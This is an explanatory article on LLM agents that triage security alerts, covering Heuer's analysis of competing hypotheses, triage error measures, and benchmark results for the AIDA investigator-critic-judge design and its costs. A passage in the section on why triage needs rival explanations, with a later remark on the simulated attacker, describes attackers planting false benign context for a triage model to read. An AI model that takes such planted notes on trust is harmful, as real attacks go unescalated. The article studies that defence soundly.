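# The costs of making automated security alert triage consider alternative explanations

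## What is alternative-hypothesis reasoning, and why force it on alert triage?

Alternative-hypothesis reasoning is any procedure that makes a language model state and test rival explanations of an event before it gives a verdict. In computer security, the verdict is often a triage decision, the initial choice to dismiss an alert as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst. Language models now do some of this triage. The extra reasoning is meant to help them dismiss fewer real attacks, including those where attackers have planted innocent-looking evidence. But it requires more model use, takes longer and may send more harmless activity to analysts.

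### From log entry to verdict

A security operations center (SOC) is the team of people and software that monitors an organisation's systems and handles security alerts. A SIEM (security information and event management system) collects logs from computers, firewalls and mail servers and lets people or programs search them. Detection rules raise an alert when a log entry matches a suspicious pattern. Many rules are deliberately broad. For example, a rule that fires on every successful mail login will catch an intruder using a stolen password, but it will also fire on every legitimate login.

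Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the alerts such rules produced at one SOC, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its network monitor raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% recorded failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason. The center runs an unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues do not expect the figures to apply to every SOC. Benign triggers are a large part of what makes triage hard, because the alert looks the same whether the activity is legitimate or hostile, and only the surrounding context distinguishes the two.

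In a traditional SOC, junior "tier-1" analysts examine the context of each alert and pass whatever they cannot rule out to more experienced colleagues in tiers 2 and 3. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) sorts the evidence analysts use into four kinds: whether the alert is relevant to the organisation, what other alerts surround it, how the affected machine normally behaves, and whether there are signs that an attack took place or succeeded. Most analysts work through this evidence by habit and tacit knowledge. In an experiment with ten tier-1 analysts at a commercial SOC, those who followed a fixed four-stage process were 2.5 times as likely to assess an alert accurately as those who did not. This suggests that the order and structure of an investigation matter, although the process did not involve comparing rival hypotheses.

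A wrongly closed alert is less likely to be corrected than a wrongly escalated one. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that a closed alert may get no further review, so an attack behind it can continue undetected. In the example workflow in Google's *Agentic Automation*, guidance for customers who build workflows around its triage agent, a high-confidence "false positive" verdict automatically closes the alert, and a person checks only verdicts of low or medium confidence. An escalation always uses analyst time, but the analyst can correct it if it was a mistake.

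A model-based triage agent does roughly what the tier-1 analyst does. Google describes its own agent in *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. By default, the agent waits five minutes after the alert so that late log entries can arrive. It then reads the alert and stops there if it classifies the activity as low risk. Otherwise, it looks up addresses, domains and file hashes in threat-intelligence databases, checks when the organisation first and last saw them, and reconstructs which process started which. It chooses further searches based on what it finds, then returns a verdict with a confidence level and an explanation. The investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) divide the same job among several model agents. One routes the alert to a suitable procedure, others query the tools, and another combines the findings into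 a verdict.

This kind of agent can search extensively without considering a second explanation. Google's agent looks for gaps in its findings, but its documentation lists no step that requires it to propose and test an alternative explanation.

### Heuer's matrix

The best-known procedure for doing so comes from intelligence work. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, collected articles that he had written between 1978 and 1986 for internal use at the CIA. His analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a guard against confirmation bias, as Dhami et al. (2019) describe it: the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has eight steps:

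1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with people of different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each, including one's own assumptions and anything that ought to be there but is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and mark each item as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant under every hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
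5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them.
6. Ask which few items carry the conclusion, and what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future observations that would count against the judgment.

The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the best one. Consistent evidence counts for much less, because it is easy to compile a long list of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis.

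Tsegai and colleagues illustrate their system with an alert in which a mail server records seven successful logins to one account within three minutes, all from one address inside the organisation's network. The logins could come from a mail client that keeps reconnecting, an approved script that reads the mailbox, or an intruder with a stolen password. In the matrix below, C means consistent and I means inconsistent. The rows marked "hypothetical" are additions that show what kind of evidence might decide between the explanations.

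| Evidence | Mail client | Approved script | Stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven successful logins in three minutes | C | C | C |
| All from one internal address | C | C | C |
| No failed login | C | C | C |
| Similar bursts from this address on most days of the past month (hypothetical) | C | C | I |
| Each login follows a dropped wireless connection (hypothetical) | C | I | I |
| No entry for this account in the list of approved scripts (hypothetical) | C | I | C |
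| Inconsistencies | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The real evidence doesn't distinguish between the explanations. A mail client that stores the right password never fails to log in, but neither does a script or a thief who has the right password. An internal address is weak reassurance because an intruder may already control a machine inside the network. These rows lack what Heuer calls diagnosticity. He compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that the patient is ill but gives very little indication of which illness it is.

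The same point has a numerical form. Heuer suggests asking, for each cell, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule then gives the odds between two hypotheses after seeing evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

If E is equally probable under both, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The letters in the matrix are less precise than these probabilities. Bursts of seven logins might be consistent with all three explanations but, say, five times as common with mail clients as with thieves, which would shift the odds. The count of inconsistencies also leaves out the first fraction on the right, the odds before any evidence. Reconnecting mail clients are much more common than stolen passwords, so an analyst could reasonably dismiss this alert even if the matrix doesn't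 settle on one explanation. Heuer says that the matrix should not determine the conclusion.

His sixth step checks the arithmetic and also shows what to search for next. If the intruder has had the password for a month, the row about earlier bursts becomes consistent with theft. If the intruder is also working from the user's own laptop, the row about dropped connections becomes consistent too, and theft has no inconsistencies left. The next search should therefore look for signs that the laptop is compromised. An agent that had accepted the "mail client" explanation would have had no reason to run that query.

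### Forms in software

A developer can force this sort of reasoning on a model in several ways, and the easiest is to change the instructions. A single prompt can ask for rival explanations along with the verdict, or the required output format can include a space for them. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which concerns fault-finding in the software of autonomous heavy vehicles, uses a format that requires the model to give counter-evidence or state that it found none. A prompt can also spell out the whole of ACH. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, offered language models a library of 12 analytic techniques, including ACH, for proposing hypotheses from incomplete case files in fields from biomedicine to IT operations. Another model judged how good the hypotheses looked. With the library, one model's rating rose by 88 points and another's fell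 by nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. Giving a model a method therefore does not guarantee better work, though these ratings are for the library as a whole and are weak evidence about ACH in triage specifically.

In same-context review, the model gives its verdict, then criticises and revises it when prompted, with its earlier reasoning still in its context. The worry is that whatever led the model to its first answer could lead it there again.

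A more elaborate version has the model write checking questions about its draft verdict, answer them, and then revise. For the login burst, the questions might be whether the account has used this address before, or whether the address appears in other accounts' activity. This turns a general doubt into facts that someone can look up. But the same model writes both the verdict and the questions, so Tsegai and colleagues group the technique with same-context review.

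Separate challenge moves the criticism into a new model call. In AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, the critic receives the alert, the proposed verdict with its stated confidence, and the evidence, but not the reasoning that led from the evidence to the verdict. It first checks that the evidence supports the verdict's factual claims. It can then flag evidence that contradicts the verdict, or a specific missing item that could change it. It cannot run its own searches.

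The most resource-intensive form adds a judge, another model call that weighs the verdict and the challenge to it against the evidence. AIDA's judge can settle the alert or request another round of searching, up to three rounds of at most five searches each. It escalates an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity, and dismisses one only on positive evidence of a harmless cause or after an investigation complete enough to justify closing it.

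The login burst went through all of these stages. The investigating agent proposed escalating, with a confidence of 0.95, because seven logins in three minutes were too close together for a person and looked like scripted access. The critic answered that the records contained no failed logins and no logins from outside, that a reconnecting mail client would leave the same trace, and that the verdict rested on frequency alone. The judge correctly dismissed the alert because the search had covered the account's surrounding history and found no link to an attack, although nothing in the records positively ruled out a stolen password. Here the alternative explanation was the harmless one, and considering it saved an analyst some work, but alternative-hypothesis reasoning can also push a verdict toward escalation.

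The order from cheapest to most expensive is approximate. Providers bill model use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. Tsegai and colleagues recorded more than twice as many tokens per alert for checking questions as for a separate challenge without a judge, although on different sets of alerts. Running one investigation several times and taking a majority vote is also expensive, but it isn't on the list because no run has to consider a rival explanation.

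### Why a triage model might need it

One reason is premature closure, which Heuer discusses as satisficing: taking the first explanation that seems good enough and looking no further. For a triage model, that explanation will usually be harmless, since nearly all alerts are harmless, and evidence that fits it is easy to find. The other reason is the cover story, false but plausible benign context that an attacker leaves in fields the model reads, such as a note on a mail account that reads "new sync script, approved by IT". The note fits a stolen account nearly as well as it fits an approved script, because the thief could have written it, so it should count for little until a record that the attacker cannot edit confirms it. (SANS Internet Storm Center's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, a version of ACH for security practitioners, has the analyst rate the credibility of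 every item, and that rating would include this doubt.) Heuer treats deception as the standard example of a hypothesis that is unproven but not disproved. A well-planned deception leaves little trace, so an analyst should keep the possibility open until something refutes it or a systematic search finds no evidence of it. Triage software does not always distinguish unproven from disproved; Wei and colleagues list "undetermined", meaning insufficient evidence, among their categories of alerts that need no action. Experiments are needed to measure how well a forced search for rival explanations protects a model against planted context.

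### Measuring the errors

Every triage decision falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are attack-related alerts that the system escalates, and false negatives (FN), here called wrong dismissals, are attack-related alerts that it dismisses. False positives (FP), here called false escalations, are harmless alerts that it escalates, and true negatives (TN) are harmless alerts that it dismisses. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

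| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all alerts | share of alerts that are attack-related |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of attack-related alerts that reach an analyst |
| False-negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | share of attack-related alerts that the system dismisses |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless alerts that the system escalates |
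| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of escalations that are attack-related |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | share of dismissals that are harmless |
| Escalation load | (TP + FP) / all alerts | share of alerts that go to analysts |
| F1 score | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | combined score, high only if both parts are high |

Many of the available measurements come from ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark by Tsegai and colleagues, who call the escalation load "Investigation Load". They warn against judging a system by this number alone, because a system that dismissed every alert would have a load of zero and miss every attack.

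The practical effect of these rates depends on alert volumes and wages, so a running example helps. All its figures are assumptions. A SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 50 are attack-related, a base rate of 0.5%. Each escalation takes an analyst 15 minutes at $60 an hour, so it costs $15. The volume is well below the 24,000 or more that Yang and colleagues found. The base rate falls between two readings of their data. Counting only alerts from successful attacks, 0.01% of 10,000 would be one alert a day, while including failed attempts would give at least 2,700. The 15 minutes is half the time given in the headline of a TechInformed trade report, *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

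In this SOC, a system that dismissed every alert would have a negative predictive value of 99.5%, despite a false-negative rate of 100%. Escalating every alert would take 2,500 analyst hours and cost $150,000 a day. Each additional percentage point in the false-positive rate sends analysts about 100 more harmless alerts a day, which take 25 hours to review and cost roughly $1,500. Each additional percentage point of recall catches an average of 0.5 more attack-related alerts a day. If extra reasoning raised recall by ten points and the false-positive rate by one, the SOC would catch five more attack-related alerts a day and spend about $1,570 more on analysts, or a little over $310 per additional alert caught, excluding the cost of the model.

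## What did a direct comparison on the same alerts find?

Tsegai and colleagues ran one model on the same 1,247 alerts under six procedures and recorded every search, token and verdict. Two of the procedures used same-context review, which made the verdicts worse in both. AIDA, the system with a separate critic and a judge, missed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts, while the best of the other five procedures missed 40.4%. However, AIDA's investigator had already found all the attack-related alerts that AIDA caught before the critic and judge reviewed its verdicts, and they only removed false escalations.

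### The recorded attack

The logs behind ALERT-BENCH come from a simulated company. *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) describes a virtual network with a mail server, a file share and an intranet site running WordPress, where programs imitated employees for several days. An attacker scanned the network, uploaded a web shell (a hidden page that runs the attacker's commands) through a vulnerable WordPress plugin, cracked passwords and gained higher privileges on the server. A second attack secretly sent files out inside DNS requests, which computers normally use to look up internet addresses.

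The dataset contains eight variations of this scenario. Tsegai and colleagues chose the one with the fewest alerts, 45,544 of the 2.66 million in the Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Alert Data Set*, to make it practical to test several systems. They replayed its logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts. An alert counts as attack-related if it matches a log entry that the dataset marks as part of the attack, and as harmless otherwise. The sample has 225 attack-related alerts and 1,022 harmless ones, a base rate of 18%.

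| Detection rule | Attack-related | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Web server error (code 400) | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The two web-error rules produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and none of the harmless ones. Nearly all the attack-related alerts came from two kinds of scan: 126 from trying long lists of addresses to find hidden pages on the web server, and 94 from probing WordPress for known weaknesses. A filter that escalated everything from the two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attack-related alerts and made no false escalations, for an F1 score of 0.989. None of the six procedures scored that high. A real SOC couldn't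 rely on such a filter, because harmless visitors cause web errors too, but its high score here shows how little the attacks in this test vary.

Simple counting also works well on this scenario. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked its Wazuh alerts by how many others the same machine had raised at around the same time. The ranking's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack-related alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, was 1.00 after rounding. Ranking by the rule's severity level gave 0.99. Counting did much worse on the scenario's network alerts (0.48 to 0.66), though a weighted mix of five such measures reached 0.99 on them. The software scored 413 alerts a second on one processor thread. Uetz and colleagues argue that more resource-intensive methods, such as language models, should be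 shown to beat this sort of baseline. Tsegai and colleagues compared language-model procedures only with one another.

### Five ways to investigate

Every procedure used the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same tools. The model started with a single alert and had to find any context itself. It could fetch related alerts by rule, machine and time, search for an address or user name, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, or look up which machine an identifier belonged to. It then escalated or dismissed the alert.

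Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in a single pass. ReAct reads each result before choosing the next search, up to five times. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict. None of these three methods requires the model to consider a rival explanation. Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) are the two methods that use same-context review, and CoVe adds checking questions.

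In the table below, some of the counts are reconstructions from the published scores.

| Procedure | Tokens per alert | F1 | Attacks missed (of 225) | False escalations (of 1,022) | Escalation load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 5,075 | 0.744 | 91 (40.4%) | 1 | 10.8% |
| ReAct | in between | 0.625 | 116 (51.6%) | 15 | 9.9% |
| Self-Consistency | 28,002 | 0.622 | 122 (54.2%) | 3 | 8.5% |
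| Self-Refine | in between | 0.550 | 115 (51.1%) | 65 | 14.0% |
| CoVe | 33,438 | 0.371 | 158 (70.2%) | 69 | 10.9% |
| AIDA | 33,942 | 0.958 | 7 (3.1%) | 12 | 18.4% |

Among the first five procedures, Direct-Prompt used the fewest tokens and had the best F1 score, while the procedure that used the most tokens had the worst. Direct-Prompt's lead over each of the other four is statistically significant, but some of the differences among those four are not. Self-Consistency used more than five times as many tokens as Direct-Prompt and missed 31 more attacks. Its voting removes some of the random variation between runs, but it can't help much when most runs make the same mistake.

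A perfect system would escalate only the 225 attack-related alerts, an escalation load of 18.0%. The first five procedures had lower loads because they closed attack-related alerts. AIDA had the highest load, but 218 of the 230 alerts it escalated were attack-related.

At least one procedure caught most of the attacks that others missed. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, all five procedures caught 32, some but not all caught 167, and none caught the other 26. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would therefore catch 199 of the 225, but it would also send analysts 143 harmless alerts and have to run five investigations on every alert.

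### Empty searches

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations by the five procedures to find out what went wrong. The clearest pattern involved searches that found nothing. The table gives the share of attack-related alerts that three of the procedures dismissed.

| Procedure | No search found a record | At least one search found a record |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
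| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

Across all five procedures, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals followed investigations that had found no records at all.

An empty result is evidence that an alert is harmless only if an attack would have left something for that search to find. By Bayes' rule, the result should shift the odds a lot when the search covers the right machine, period and identifiers, and hardly at all otherwise. For example, searching the mail logs for a user name is useless for judging a web scan, because the scanner never logs in to the mail server. None of the five procedures checked whether the searches had covered enough. The mistake of relying on empty results from inadequate searches is hard to notice because most alerts are harmless. Of the 1,148 dismissals that followed completely empty investigations, 937 were correct.

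More searching often made triage worse. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack-related alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. It probably did worse than Direct-Prompt because it ended up with no records more often. On the 120 attack-related alerts where both procedures found records, they escalated nearly the same number, 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct.

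These are correlations, and alerts with little activity around them may be harder to recognise for other reasons. Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control. Finding no records changed the dismissal rate for harmless alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points. This support is weaker than it seems, because every procedure dismissed at least 93% of them and the rate had little room to rise. Still, the comparison on the 120 shared alerts suggests that the search results mattered more than the style of reasoning.

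The model also didn't search harder before dismissing an alert, even though a wrong dismissal may never be reviewed. Depending on the procedure, it made between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation. Counting only searches that found something, ReAct averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, while CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. This partly reflects the same pattern, because investigations that found little usually ended in dismissal.

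### Reviewing a verdict in the same context

Self-Refine and CoVe both reach a verdict before reviewing it, so they can be scored before and after the review. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong. The table again includes reconstructed counts.

| Procedure | Attacks caught, before → after | False escalations, before → after | F1, before → after |
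|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 116 → 110 | 8 → 65 | 0.665 → 0.550 |
| CoVe | 121 → 67 | 16 → 69 | 0.669 → 0.371 |

Tsegai and colleagues report that the errors moved in different directions. Of Self-Refine's 95 changes, 73 turned a dismissal into an escalation. CoVe turned 79 escalations into dismissals and lost almost half of the attacks it had caught. Its other 78 changes turned dismissals into escalations, and its false escalations rose by 53. CoVe escalated 137 alerts before the review and 136 after it, so a manager watching only that total would not have noticed these changes.

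In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model reread the same evidence and reached a different conclusion without retrieving any new record. This is evidence against only two review procedures on one model, and a better prompt might do less damage. But it suggests that asking a model to doubt itself is unlikely to help much if the investigation never collected the evidence needed to settle the question.

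### AIDA's investigator, critic and judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to address these failures. Its investigator must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it before the critic and judge review the case. Ordinary code runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run. An empty search therefore stays on record as an open gap unless it helps establish a harmless explanation. The critic rates the strength of its objection from 0 to 1.

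The standards of proof are deliberately unequal. The investigator's and judge's instructions state that a missed attack is substantially worse than an unnecessary escalation. The judge needs concrete evidence to escalate, but that evidence can be in the alert itself. For scans and other one-step events, the prompts warn that the alert's content may be the only sign of an attack. The investigator should therefore prefer escalation if a web request carries the fingerprint of an attack tool, even when its own searches add little. To limit unnecessary escalations, the prompts also tell the judge not to treat other suspicious activity on the same machine as conclusive, and to decide whether this particular alert is part of it.

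In the example of the seven mail logins, the investigator also relied on a label that linked the alert to "Valid Accounts", an attack technique in which intruders use real credentials. The critic pointed out that every successful login gets this label, so it couldn't be used to tell an intruder from the account's owner. The critic rated this objection at 0.85. Without the label, the investigator had only the timing of the logins, which was not concrete evidence of an attack. The judge then concluded, with a confidence of 0.90, that the investigation was complete enough to dismiss the alert.

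AIDA used an average of 33,942 tokens, 12.7 seconds and $0.109 per alert. CoVe cost about the same. AIDA caught 86 of the 91 attacks that Direct-Prompt had missed, and 23 of the 26 that all five earlier procedures had missed. It averaged 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Only ten of its attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for each of the other procedures.

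AIDA wrongly dismissed seven alerts, including all three from a scan of network services and one of the two from the attacker gaining higher privileges. These are too few alerts to estimate how well AIDA handles either type of attack. Three of the seven had log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, so the model could not distinguish them using the log line alone.

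### What each role contributed

The judge overruled the investigator on 31 of the 1,247 alerts, each time reversing a decision to escalate a harmless alert. The investigator's own verdicts therefore already caught the same 218 attacks, but with 43 false escalations, which the critic and judge cut to 12. In this comparison, the separate challenge never stopped the investigator from dismissing an attack too early, which is the usual hope for alternative-hypothesis reasoning. This matters for deciding which verdicts are worth challenging.

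It is also unclear how much the judge added to the critic in this run. The critic rated its objection at 0.8 or higher in all 31 reversed cases and at 0.2 or lower in the other 1,216. A rule that reversed the verdict whenever the rating passed 0.5 would have given the same results without a judge. The judge never triggered a second round of searching, so this run did not test that part of the design.

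Tsegai and colleagues then removed roles one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related.

| Roles | Tokens per alert | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attacks missed | False escalations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 6,737 | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 4 | 5 |
| Investigator and critic | 14,589 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 3 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 15,383 | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 2 | 4 |
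| All three | 36,988 | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 4 | 1 |

The investigator alone reached an F1 of 0.917 while using only about a third more tokens than Direct-Prompt had used on the full sample.

Adding the critic and letting it make the final decision more than doubled token use and lowered the F1 score. This version caught one more attack but made four more false escalations. A critic designed to look for problems may not be a good decision-maker, even if its objections are useful to someone else.

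The system used about as many tokens with only a judge added as with only a critic added, but with the judge it missed two fewer attacks and made one fewer false escalation than the investigator alone.

The full system had the highest F1, 0.952, because it made only one false escalation. Compared with the investigator alone, it missed the same number of attacks and escalated four fewer harmless alerts, but it used 5.5 times as many tokens, or about 9 million more over the 300 alerts.

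Only removing the judge made a statistically significant difference from the full system, lowering F1 by 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.131). Removing the critic lowered F1 by 0.006 (−0.020 to 0.061), so the experiment doesn't show that the critic contributes anything of its own. The difference between the full system and the investigator alone, 0.035, is not significant either (−0.004 to 0.093). But the full sample is better evidence on that comparison, and 31 correct reversals with no incorrect ones are very unlikely to be luck. The critic and judge together do reduce false escalations on these alerts, though it's uncertain whether a judge could achieve most of that reduction without a critic, using less than half the tokens.

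The answer also depends on the relative seriousness of the two errors, which F1 does not take into account. Compared with the full system, the version without a critic missed two fewer attacks and made three more false escalations. If a missed attack is much worse than a false escalation, which is the assumption in AIDA's own prompts, the version without a critic did better. But a difference of two attacks is far too small to be conclusive.

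The investigator's lead over the earlier procedures is harder to explain. ReAct had the same model, tools and limit of five searches, but it caught 109 attacks, exactly half as many as AIDA's investigator. The most likely reason is the investigator's instructions, which tell it to try other search terms after an empty result and not to treat missing records as evidence that an alert is harmless. They also describe the kinds of clue that scanning tools leave, and scans make up nearly all of the attacks in this benchmark. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which kept the test alerts separate but still tuned AIDA somewhat to this network and attacker. They report no run in which Direct-Prompt or ReAct received the investigator's instructions, so a large part of AIDA's advantage could come from a better prompt, which costs very little per alert.

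### Other models and a second scenario

The full AIDA procedure gave very different results with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models were tested on the same 300 alerts, and GPT-4.1 is included for comparison. The error counts were calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | F1 | Attacks missed (of 54) | False escalations (of 246) |
|---|---|---|---|
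| GPT-4.1 | 0.952 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.952 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0.777 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.717 | 21 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.656 | 13 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 49 | 43 |

Qwen3.5 9B has only 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but matched GPT-4.1, so a SOC may be able to run this kind of triage on its own hardware. Size alone did not predict success, since GPT-OSS has 120 billion parameters and missed 21 attacks, more than a third of the total. The models also made different kinds of errors. Gemma caught every attack but escalated 31 harmless alerts, while GPT-OSS made few false escalations. Setting unequal standards of proof in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them.

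Extra rounds of searching also had mixed effects. With them, GPT-OSS corrected seven wrong verdicts and didn't change any from right to wrong. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 but changed 33 from right to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA on a second scenario from the same collection, using the same prompts. This scenario includes a wider range of attack steps, and only 20 of the 337 sampled alerts were attack-related. AIDA caught 19 of them and escalated two harmless alerts, for an F1 of 0.927. The critic and judge again correctly reversed proposed escalations, in this case seven involving harmless mail logins.

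The one missed attack was part of a scan for hidden web pages. The investigator searched the logs for the exact page address in the alert, which appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert. Searching for the scanner's address would probably have found the other requests. The critic and judge received the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the dismissal. The critic can't run searches, so it can only catch this kind of mistake by recognising that evidence is missing.

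This is encouraging, but the sample of 20 attacks is small, and the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 76% to 99%. Landauer and colleagues also built all eight scenarios around the same environment and attack cases, varying details such as scan intensity, the number of servers and employees' habits, so the second scenario doesn't test performance on an unrelated organisation.

### How far the results apply

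The dataset may affect which errors a model makes, as well as how many. In *SecAlertBench*, a benchmark of 8,322 alerts from three large companies, 16 models judged each alert from its own record. On average, they caught 79.7% of the attacks but escalated 44.1% of the harmless alerts. GPT-4.1 with Direct-Prompt leaned the other way on ALERT-BENCH, missing 40.4% of attacks and escalating 0.1% of harmless alerts. The models, alerts and access to evidence all differed, so it's hard to say which of these was responsible. But a SOC can't assume that its own triage model will lean towards dismissal just because GPT-4.1 did on ALERT-BENCH.

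Nearly all the attack-related alerts also come from web scans within a single simulated campaign, and a model that recognises one request from a scan will probably recognise many of the others. The confidence intervals treat the alerts as independent, so they are likely to be too narrow. The 18% base rate is also much higher than the 0.5% in the running example. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.5%, AIDA would escalate more than two harmless alerts for every attack-related one.

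GPT-4.1 is old for a test published in late 2026. The version Tsegai and colleagues used dates from April 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page describes it as a non-reasoning model and recommends starting with GPT-5 for complex tasks. Newer models may need less help from an elaborate procedure. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested models on recorded network traffic and found large differences between generations. On 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 96% of the time and the older GPT-4o-mini 75%. On another 35 alerts, GPT-5 was right 97.1% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 51.4%. But Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found that newer Gemini models used as a triage filter still removed 31–44% of the attacks they were shown.

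The simulated attacker in ALERT-BENCH also scanned noisily and planted no false explanations for the triage model to read. AIDA's judge accepts a positive harmless explanation as grounds for dismissing an alert, so an attacker would try to supply one. AIDA's 3.1% miss rate was therefore measured only against an attacker who did not try to deceive the model.

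## How much money and time does the extra reasoning take?

For a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, running AIDA instead of Direct-Prompt on every alert would add about $930 a day to the model bill at GPT-4.1's prices. With OpenAI's newer models, the same number of tokens would add from about $50 to $5,200 a day. The delay is a smaller problem as long as alerts don't have to queue for the model, because AIDA takes 12.7 seconds per alert, far less than an analyst needs.

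### The price of one alert

Providers charge different prices for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by its price and adds up the results. An investigation usually makes several calls to the model, so its cost is a sum over calls:

$$\text{cost per alert} = \sum_{\text{calls}} \left( \text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price} \right)$$

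GPT-4.1 costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. Tsegai and colleagues report only a total token count for each procedure, without separating input from output. Their costs per alert are $0.016 for Direct-Prompt, $0.107 for CoVe and $0.109 for AIDA. All three equal $3.20 per million tokens, which is GPT-4.1's average price if 80% of the tokens are input. Three such different procedures are unlikely to have exactly the same split, so Tsegai and colleagues probably assumed it. If 30% of AIDA's tokens were output instead of 20%, an alert would cost about $0.13.

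In the running example, Direct-Prompt would cost $160 a day and AIDA $1,090. The difference is $930 a day, or about $340,000 a year. That money could instead pay analysts to review 62 escalations a day.

Most of this money goes on the critic and the judge. At $3.20 per million tokens, the daily bill would be $216 for the investigator alone, $467 with a critic, $492 with a judge and $1,184 with both, based on token counts from the experiment that removed AIDA's roles. A critic alone added 7,852 tokens per alert and a judge alone added 8,646, but the two together added 30,251, much more than the sum. Having the judge read the critic's objection can't account for most of the gap, because an objection is only a few sentences long. When pricing a similar system, it is safer to measure the cost of the whole system, since adding up the parts would have underestimated AIDA's bill by more than a third.

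### Paying to read the same evidence again

A call to a language model normally starts from nothing, so the software has to send the instructions, the alert and all the evidence collected so far every time. Suppose the instructions and alert take up A tokens and each search result adds E tokens. An agent that makes k searches calls the model k + 1 times, and its total input is

$$(k+1)\,A + \frac{k(k+1)}{2}\,E$$

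With 1,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens per result, five searches produce only 3,500 tokens of distinct text, but the SOC pays for 13,500 tokens of input because each call resends the earlier text. Doubling the searches to ten would nearly triple the input, to 38,500 tokens. After five searches, a critic that reads everything once adds another 3,500 tokens, and so does a judge. A challenge always comes late, when calls cost the most because they include the most evidence.

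AIDA limits this growth by giving its investigator the newest search result in full but only short summaries of earlier ones. The code that runs the searches also removes fields the investigation doesn't need.

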